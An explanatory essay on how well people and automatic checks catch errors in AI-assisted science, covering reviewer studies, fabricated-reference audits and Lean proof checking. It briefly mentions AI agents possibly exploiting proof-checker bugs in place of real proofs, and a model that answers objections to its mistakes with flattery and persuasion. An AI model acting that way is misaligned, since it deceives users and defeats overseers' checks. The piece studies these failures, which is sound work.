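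Checking only that each extracted number appears in the paper will miss the most deceptive errors, in which a real number is assigned to the wrong outcome, time point or group. To catch these, the checker has to read the text around the number. Romanov and colleagues' expert prompt helps by asking the model for supporting quotations, which show the checker where to start reading.

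## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

Most advice on using language models in science ends with a person checking the output, so its value depends on how many errors that person catches. Researchers can measure this by giving reviewers outputs with planted errors, or outputs already known to be wrong, and counting how many errors they find. In several such experiments, experts missed more than half of the errors.

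### Journal reviewers and planted errors

Reviewers missed most errors long before language models existed. In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names or asking the reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

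In a larger experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. Some of them then received training, but it had little effect, and the average on the third paper was only 3.0.

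These figures may understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the rest. But this can't explain why reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported even fewer errors. A better reason for caution is that the reviewers were judging a study's methods, with no correct version to compare the paper against. Someone comparing a table with its source has an easier job and should do better.

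### Automation bias

People who check a machine's output also have to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept the output and overlook evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, which Parasuraman and Manzey gave in 2010, that people have limited attention and devote less of it to work that a machine seems to be handling.

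*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

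*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested whether AI errors still mislead physicians who have been trained to evaluate AI output critically. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered this skill. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Blinded assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% on average in the group given correct recommendations and 73.3% in the group given some flawed ones. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

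Those averages cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the physicians with the flawed set did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they averaged only about 62% on the three with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger still. But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

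In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the 7% doesn't measure how often the experts accepted wrong advice. They switched to the AI's side of the clinical threshold 67 times, and more than half of those switches made their answer worse. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

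### Explanations that persuade

A language model can also give reasons for its answer, which should help a reviewer spot a bad answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 crowdworkers in five groups. Each person judged 20 claims that other people had deliberately made hard to verify. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages.

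Overall, people who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 74% of the claims correctly, about the same as those who read the passages (73%) and well above those who had no help (59%). They took one minute per claim, while people who read the passages took two and a half. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims. On those, people who read the explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people who read the passages. People spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed anything suspicious.

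In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found similar results with experts and a newer system. Their 46 physicians, who worked in dermatology, answered 16 questions each. They then saw an answer from CORA, a model that looks up and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After rating whether each citation supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

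The published counts also let us calculate the physicians' accuracy on the questions that CORA got wrong, which came up in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of those (52%) before they saw CORA's answer and in 31 (34%) afterwards. Their accuracy fell by almost the same amount as the crowdworkers', even though the physicians could see the cited evidence.

The citations seem to have been part of the problem. Physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The counts are small, and the misleading citations were not assigned at random, so the questions in the second group may simply have been harder. Still, checking a source protects readers only if they can tell whether a passage supports a claim or merely concerns the same subject.

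Other experiments had more mixed results. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while clickable sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024, *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*) found that a model's wrong labels misled crowdworkers, though the workers were less confident in the answers they got wrong as a result.

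In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowdworkers decide whether to use a model's verdict on a claim or do more research. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance in this experiment. This contradicts Si and colleagues less than it seems to, because all participants could open the evidence in the same window, and the group without explanations still saw the model's verdict and how certain it was.

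In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who saw through ChatGPT's wrong explanations most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, ChatGPT called a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so a reviewer who depends on this clue will catch a smaller share of these models' errors.

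### When errors are rare

In most of these experiments, between a fifth and a half of the outputs were wrong. But a scientist checking a good model may see one error in 50 or 500 items, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

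When errors are rare, reviewers miss more of them, partly from boredom and partly because most of the values they look up turn out to be correct. Suppose a reviewer reads through 10,000 extracted values and looks up any that seem odd, which catches 70% of the errors but also flags 1% of the correct values. If 2% of the values are wrong, the reviewer looks up 140 errors and 98 correct values, so most lookups find an error. If 0.2% are wrong, the reviewer looks up 14 errors and about 100 correct values. After a few hours of finding mostly correct values, a sensible reviewer starts to ignore weaker suspicions and therefore misses some errors.

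As a model improves, its errors become fewer but may also be harder to see. A developer will notice and fix invented values and impossible units sooner than a death rate from the wrong time point, so a larger share of the remaining errors look exactly like correct answers.

### The arithmetic of review

Now suppose the reviewer checks all 10,000 values against the papers, and 2% of the values (200) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors leaves 60 in the table, and one who catches 40% leaves 120. At 30 seconds a value, which is quick for finding a number in a PDF and reading the text around it, one pass takes about 83 hours, or two full working weeks.

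A second reviewer with the same 70% detection rate would reduce the 60 errors to 18, provided that the two reviewers' misses are independent. In general, if a model gets a share $e$ of $N$ values wrong and $k$ independent reviewers each have a detection rate $d$, the number of errors left is

$$N e\,(1-d)^k$$

Misses are rarely independent, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that 150 of the 200 errors are easy, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other 50 are numbers taken from the wrong row, and each reviewer catches only 10% of those. One reviewer still catches 70% overall, but two reviewers leave 42 errors, compared with 18 if their misses were independent. A third reviewer reduces the total only to 37, and nearly all of those are wrong-row numbers. Another 83 hours would be better used on a different sort of check, such as reading only the row and column labels.

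The next table shows what could happen as the model improves and the reviewer's detection rate falls. The detection rates are made up, but the fall is consistent with the evidence on rare errors.

| Share of values wrong | Errors in 10,000 values | Detection rate | Errors left | Review time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 70% | 60 | 36 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 40% | 60 | 2 hours |
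| 0.2% | 20 | 20% | 16 | 21 hours |

The model makes half as many errors in the second row as in the first, but the finished table contains no fewer, because the reviewer catches a smaller share. A scientist who assumes that the reviewer still catches 70% would expect 30 errors in the finished table, when there are 60. In the third row the model makes only 20 errors, so even a poor review leaves fewer than before. A better model is therefore usually worth having. But most of the improvement now comes from the model, and the review finds four errors in two weeks. A laboratory might reasonably stop checking every value at that point, unless a single wrong one could do serious harm.

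### The cost of going back to the source

Few scientists have two weeks to check a table. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who reported a net time saving from AI saved just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Of these scientists, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI outputs and 46% spend more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

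A quarter of seven hours a week is 1.75 hours, enough to check 210 values at 30 seconds each. At that pace, checking the table of 10,000 values would take about 48 weeks.

About 44% of the scientists also said that the main bottleneck in their research had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and people's estimates of their own time are rough. The trend is still plausible, because a model can propose a hundred hypotheses in an afternoon and each one needs an experiment. Reviewers cannot reduce this backlog by reading carefully, because an untested hypothesis has no source to compare it with.

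In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) used OpenAI's records to analyse more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output, and they did so more often when the task needed more expertise. They may have checked the answers to their other requests outside the chat.

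Asking the model whether its output is correct is also a poor substitute for checking the paper. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard experiment in which management consultants challenged mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model's replies defended the answer with flattery and other persuasive techniques.

Review also tends to be weakest where checking takes the most work. People are more likely to defer to an AI's output when it is harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. A reviewer will readily compare a number with a table on the same screen. If checking the number requires opening a supplementary file, converting units and working out which patients were counted, the reviewer will be much more tempted to accept it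 because it looks about right.

### The reference that Topaz missed

Maxim Topaz had studied AI for 15 years when a chatbot polishing his commentary invented a reference, and he missed it in his own check. He told 林 that the fake reference also survived several rounds of revision. In his account to CBS News for *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, it got past several layers of peer review as well.

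Invented references of this kind are hard to notice because, as Topaz describes them, they follow the journal's format, name real researchers in the field, fit the subject and have a believable date. Someone who checks a reference list only by reading it will approve them, and knowing the field may even make them harder to notice, because the names are familiar. Looking up a title takes about a minute and would expose a fake, but doing this for 60 references takes an hour of dull work in which nearly every title turns out to exist.

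Topaz considers it unreasonable to expect peer reviewers to verify every reference, according to ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026). His experience led him to run a large audit of published papers for *The Lancet*. Each round of polishing with a chatbot can also add something new, so an author who checked an earlier version still has to check the final one, or at least compare the two.

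### Ways to make review work better

Some of these failures come from how the work is arranged, which a laboratory can change. The simplest improvement is to put the source text beside each claim, because people usually don't follow links. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, participants opened one or more sources only 22–28% of the time. When Warren and colleagues put the evidence in the same window, participants said it was the most useful information they had, whether the model was right or wrong.

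Reviewers may catch more errors if they don't see the model's explanation. Warren and colleagues' participants used the evidence less when they also had an explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both the explanation and the passages were right about 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. Those who saw both also took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation no longer saved time. Each group had only 16 people, so the difference in accuracy could be partly chance.

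Si and colleagues also showed people ChatGPT's arguments both for and against each claim. This raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that the single explanation got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. At those rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time, and nobody would use a model that inaccurate for data extraction. A reviewer whose job is to find the remaining errors might still prefer to see both sides, because a false alarm means a second look at the paper, while a missed error ends up in the results.

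To find what the table leaves out, such as the missing values in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, the reviewer can list what the paper reports and then look for each item in the table. The passages beside the entries don't show these omissions.

Another approach, known as cognitive forcing, is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that this can reduce over-reliance. But the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and some still gave up correct answers after seeing the model's. An independent first answer therefore protects the result only if the reviewer cannot later change it unnoticed.

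This is easy to arrange for data extraction. One person extracts the values without seeing the model's table, a program lists the disagreements, and a second person settles each one by checking the paper. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of the 10,000 values and the person, independently, on 10%. Both are wrong on about 20 values. If they make the same mistake on a fifth of those, only four errors go unnoticed, compared with 60 in an ordinary review. This method requires a full manual extraction, which takes 333 hours at two minutes a value, and nearly 1,200 disagreements must then be settled. That makes sense for the few outcomes on which a paper's conclusion depends, but hardly for every column.

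A laboratory can also plant errors, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Suppose someone changes 50 correct values in a table, and the reviewer finds 35 of them along with 126 real errors. The detection rate is then about 70%, so the table probably had about 180 real errors, of which about 54 remain. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Misplaced decimal points would inflate the detection rate because they are easy to spot, so mistakes that the same model made in earlier work are a better choice. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and restore the correct values afterwards.

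Planted errors may improve a reviewer's performance as well as measure it. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave people short bursts of searching with common targets and immediate feedback. This helped them keep finding targets when these became rare again. Searching a screen is not the same as reading a table of trial results, but a morning's practice on known errors would take little effort.

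Finally, warnings can show reviewers where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and saw a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A reviewer with limited time could use such lights to decide which values to check first, although a green light on a wrong value might make that error even harder to notice.

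## What do fabricated references show about checking in practice?

References are an unusually clear test of whether people check a model's output, because a cited work either exists or it doesn't, and looking up its title takes about a minute. Authors can do this before they submit, and reviewers, editors and the moderators of preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before peer review) can do it afterwards. In 2026 two teams searched millions of papers for fabricated references that had got past all of these people.

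### Counting references that match nothing

The estimate of 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025 comes from Zhao and colleagues, who examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The team searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, and accepted small differences so that a spelling mistake would not count as a fabrication. They found matches for 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed news articles, reports and other non-academic items from the rest, and re-extracted titles that software had garbled. The team looked up the remaining 1.54% in Google Scholar.

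Some real works fail every one of these steps, for example because a journal published them under a title in another language. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not label any single reference as fabricated. They took the share of unmatched references when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 as the normal error rate, and counted only the increase since then. Leaving out an adjustment for the mix of journals that people cite, the estimate for month $t$ is

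$$\epsilon_t = u_t - u_0$$

where $u_t$ is the share of references unmatched in that month and $u_0$ is the share in November 2022. If 0.2% of references failed to match then and 0.6% fail now, the method attributes 0.4% to fabrication. That is two thirds of the unmatched references, but the method cannot tell which two thirds.

This method would also count references as fabricated if they had become harder to match since 2022 for other reasons, such as software garbling more titles. To test this, eight students looked up 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections by hand, without AI tools. According to Zhao and colleagues' supplementary material, the share that did not exist was broadly what the method predicted.

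By August 2025, the estimated share of fabricated references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences. The team's counts stop in that month, so the total for 2025 includes an estimate made by extending the growth curve to December.

### The *Lancet* audit

Maxim Topaz, who had missed an invented reference in his own commentary, led the other audit. *The Lancet* published it as a letter in May 2026, and beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reprints much of the text. His team took 2.5 million open-access PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier. A program fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference in the paper.

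A mismatch could mean a wrong number, a shortened title or an invented work. Software and then a language model filtered out the formatting problems, and the team searched four databases for the remaining works. It counted a work as fabricated if no database contained it, and as a reference error if it existed under a different identifier. For example, "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" was probably a careless version of a longer, real title.

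Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. A check that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of 97.1 million references would raise about 97,000 false alarms. After all the filters, the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, up to 18 February.

Three reviewers checked 500 entries and estimated that 91% of the references the system called fabricated really were. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are false alarms. The team did not measure how many fabrications the system missed.

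The *Lancet* audit probably missed a great many fabricated references. In the last quarter of 2025 it found 51.3 per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive a few months earlier. A reader's comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests a likely reason. The audit skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented work usually has none. The *Lancet* figures are therefore more useful for the trend than for the total.

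### Are language models the cause?

Both teams saw the steepest rise in fabricated references begin in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the *Lancet* letter attributes the gap to publishing delays of 100 to 200 days. That can't be the main reason, because the rise began at the same time on preprint servers, where papers appear with little delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that chatbots had begun to search the web and supply citations themselves.

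They also found more fabricated references in papers whose abstracts resembled AI writing, and in the subfields where such writing was most common (a correlation of 0.44). Language models therefore probably drove much of the rise, though these patterns don't show how any particular reference was fabricated. Topaz likewise told 林 that his audit had not determined the cause. Some of the papers may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in 2025, with 15 fabricated references between them on subjects ranging from gene editing to gut bacteria. Paper mills can use language models too, so the two explanations overlap.

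Most of the affected papers look less suspicious. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of them had only one or two fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues also found that the increase was mostly in papers with a few unmatched references among many sound ones. We would expect this pattern if authors accept a model's suggestions without looking up every title.

### How far the fabrications got

Moderators at arXiv reject manuscripts with fabricated references more often than other manuscripts, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references still get past moderation. The moderators mainly look for unsuitable or poor submissions and do not audit reference lists, so this figure does not measure how many fabricated references a deliberate check would catch.

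Journals have more chances to catch fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. If a co-author, two reviewers and an editor had each checked the list and independently caught half of the fabrications, only about 6% would have remained. For 85.3% to remain, each of the four would have had to catch only about 4%, which suggests that hardly anyone looked.

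The comparison may be a little unfair to journals because it leaves out preprints they rejected, some perhaps for their references. But authors often cut references during revision for unrelated reasons, so journals may not deserve credit for all of the 14.7% that disappeared.

Corrections after publication are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected and that "most people assume someone is checking". Some of those papers had been out for only a few weeks when the audit ended, and their publishers may not have known about the problem.

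Authors are in the best position to check references, since they are supposed to have read the works they cite. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citations in computer science, surveyed 97 researchers. According to the librarian Aaron Tay, 41.5% copied reference entries in BibTeX, a file format for bibliographies, without checking them. With so few respondents, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The figure also doesn't measure how many researchers would miss a reference invented by a chatbot, because copying is fairly safe when the entry comes from a publisher's website.

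The audits count only the fabricated references that get published, so authors may catch many others. Suppose models supply 5% of all references and invent a fifth of those. Then 1% of references would be fabricated before anyone checked, and a published rate of 0.27% would mean that authors and journals had caught 73% of them. If models supply only 1.5% of references, the same published rate would mean that authors and journals had caught only 10%. Neither audit measured how many references came from models, so neither can show what share of fabrications authors catch.

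Zhao and colleagues found lower rates of fabricated references in papers by larger teams, where more people could have noticed a problem. Larger teams may also rely less on models for their references.

Looking up a title may not expose a fabricated reference, because Google Scholar creates entries for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. They accepted such an entry only if several papers cited it, since a single paper's fabricated reference can create the entry that seems to confirm it. An author should therefore open the paper itself.

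### Bans and limits at arXiv

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, has announced a one-year ban for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Tay reports that such evidence includes non-existent references and a chatbot's leftover comments. After the ban, authors can post a paper only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. The rule allows authors to use AI but makes them responsible for everything they submit.

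It makes sense to put this duty on authors, because each would have little to check, while moderators would have to check every paper. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the site received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. At 30 references per paper and one minute per reference, checking them all would take about 20,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for more than a hundred people. Software can do most of these lookups, but someone still has to examine the doubtful ones.

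In October, arXiv also began limiting authors to two submissions a month (Gooding, 2026). Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures. It may give moderators more time per paper, but it doesn't directly address fabricated references.

### Do the newest models still invent references?

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% as expired, meaning the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. Another 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. TechInsider's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), a Russian account of the study, puts the average lifetime of an effect at about 16 months.

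The finding that language models often invent references is out of date. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely fabricated citations. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) puts the rate for the leading models at or close to zero.

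These results do not contradict the audits, which end in February 2026. Researchers wrote the audited papers with models from 2025 or earlier, before GPT-6.1 Sol or Sonnet 5.5 existed. If the newest models do as well in everyday use as in the retest, audits of papers published in 2027 should find fewer fabrications.

The fall may be slow, because many people use older or cheaper models. Suppose that nine researchers in ten use a model that invents 0.1% of its references, and the tenth uses one that invents 20%. If each takes the same number of references from a model, about 2% of them will be fabricated, and the tenth researcher will account for 96% of the fabrications. Queen and Zou note that a finding can expire overall and still hold strongly for some models. In legal work, hallucination rates for free and low-cost models are probably not improving, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI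 reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

The accuracy of a model's references also depends on the request. A model writing a literature review can choose works it can cite correctly, but it has no such choice when asked to turn PubMed numbers into references, as Copilot was for the retracted PNAS commentary. A model could therefore pass Queen and Zou's test and still get references wrong on that task.

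Access to a search tool helps models avoid fabricating references, but doesn't always prevent it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that models and research agents cited as evidence. Between 3% and 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, and had probably never existed. The archive doesn't hold every page, so a few of these may have been real.

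Academic search tools do better because they restrict what the model can cite. In the usual design, a program retrieves real papers and labels them, the model cites the labels, and ordinary code rejects any label that was not in the search results. Tay checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and all the works existed. About a fifth of the references had faulty details, such as a wrong year or a missing identifier. With a sample this small, the true rate of fabrication could still be as high as 3%.

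### Real papers that do not support the claim

A reference can also be real but not support the sentence that cites it. Suppose a paper claims that a drug prevents strokes in healthy adults and cites a trial of men who had already had a heart attack. The title, authors and journal are correct, so a lookup will find nothing wrong. Academic search tools can produce this kind of citation too. Tay points out that a model can cite one retrieved paper for a claim it took from another, or cite the right paper but overstate its result.

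Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a "bigger and more important problem" than invented ones. Zhao and colleagues also think real citations attached to unsupported claims are more common than invented ones and harder to detect. Their audit could not measure how common they are, because it compared titles and did not examine the papers' contents.

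*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tests for one form of this error. The researchers asked 22 models whether a research question had already been studied and gave them a list of papers to consult. For each paper a model cited, coders recorded how closely the paper addressed the question according to the model's answer. The main finding was that models make new research sound as if it has already been done. For example, a model might tell a scientist planning a trial of melatonin in shift workers over sixty that someone has already done it, based on a study of nurses in their thirties. The coders were also language models, so their agreement with one another does not show that they judged the papers correctly.

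Checking that a cited work supports a claim takes far longer than checking that the work exists. If finding and reading the relevant passage takes 15 minutes per reference, 30 references take seven and a half hours, compared with half an hour to confirm that they exist at one minute each. Authors and reviewers who don't check that references exist are unlikely to check whether they support the claims.

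Editors disagree about how seriously to treat a paper with an invented reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue that the journal should retract it. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health thinks the response should depend on how much the paper's results rely on the reference, and Topaz takes a similar view. A fabricated reference in a background sentence may not affect the results, but it shows that the authors cited something they had not read, which is a good reason to check whether the real references around it support the claims. As models stop inventing references, readers will lose this warning sign, even if authors are no more careful.

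## Which errors can automatic checks rule out?

A program checks every reference and every value in a table the same way, however many there are. It can therefore rule out some errors completely, which no human reviewer can guarantee. But it finds only the errors it was built to find, so a pass means much more for some checks than for others. The table ranks five kinds of check by how much a pass establishes, strongest first.

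| Check | What a pass establishes | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant |
| Recomputation | The result follows from the inputs by a given formula | Wrong inputs, or the wrong formula |
| Database lookup | The output agrees with an entry in the database | Whether the cited work supports the claim |
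| Program tests | The code gave the expected results on certain cases | Every other case |
| Model judge | Another model noticed no error | Errors that both models tend to make |

The order is rough, because a thorough set of tests can be worth more than a lookup in a database with many gaps.

### How a proof assistant works

In Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, both the theorem and its proof are written in a formal language. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$ and conclude that their sum is $2(m+n)$. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that this step follows from the rule for multiplying out brackets, which Lean's library has already derived from more basic definitions. If the proof had $2mn$ instead of $2(m+n)$, the kernel would reject it.

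Every step of a proof has to pass the checker's kernel. A checker is sound if it accepts a proof only when the conclusion follows from the axioms. A sound checker gives the same guarantee whether the proof came from a professor or from a language model that was guessing.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean's developers therefore recommend exporting a proof and running it through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). During 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but built a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof of its soundness.

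No checker can verify that the theorem is the one the mathematician had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal statement is that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ when $n$ is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false.

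People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required $n$ to be both above 3 and below 2, the theorem would be trivially true because no such $n$ exists, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, it says that

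$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\ s \neq 1 \text{ and } s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\}, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the real part of the complex number $s$. The proof runs to 17 million lines. Someone reading a line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to get through it.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how mathematicians certified the proof the next day without reading it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. The export contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere with the checkers.

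They also had to confirm that the proof proved the right theorem. Its 17 million lines could have included a trivial statement labeled the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contained only the statement of the hypothesis and used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

A doctored copy of Mathlib could have invalidated this comparison. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the copy used was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. The theorem also depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because a file could otherwise assume the hypothesis as a new axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

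People still had to judge whether Mathlib's statement means what Riemann meant. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and it is short enough to read in a minute. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it sixteen months before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

Other theorems are much harder to state. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

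A certified proof can also be hard to understand. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to one such proof, and the guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Mathematicians know from the certified proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most of the work of explaining why in ordinary mathematical language remains to be done.

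### OpenAI's 722 preprints

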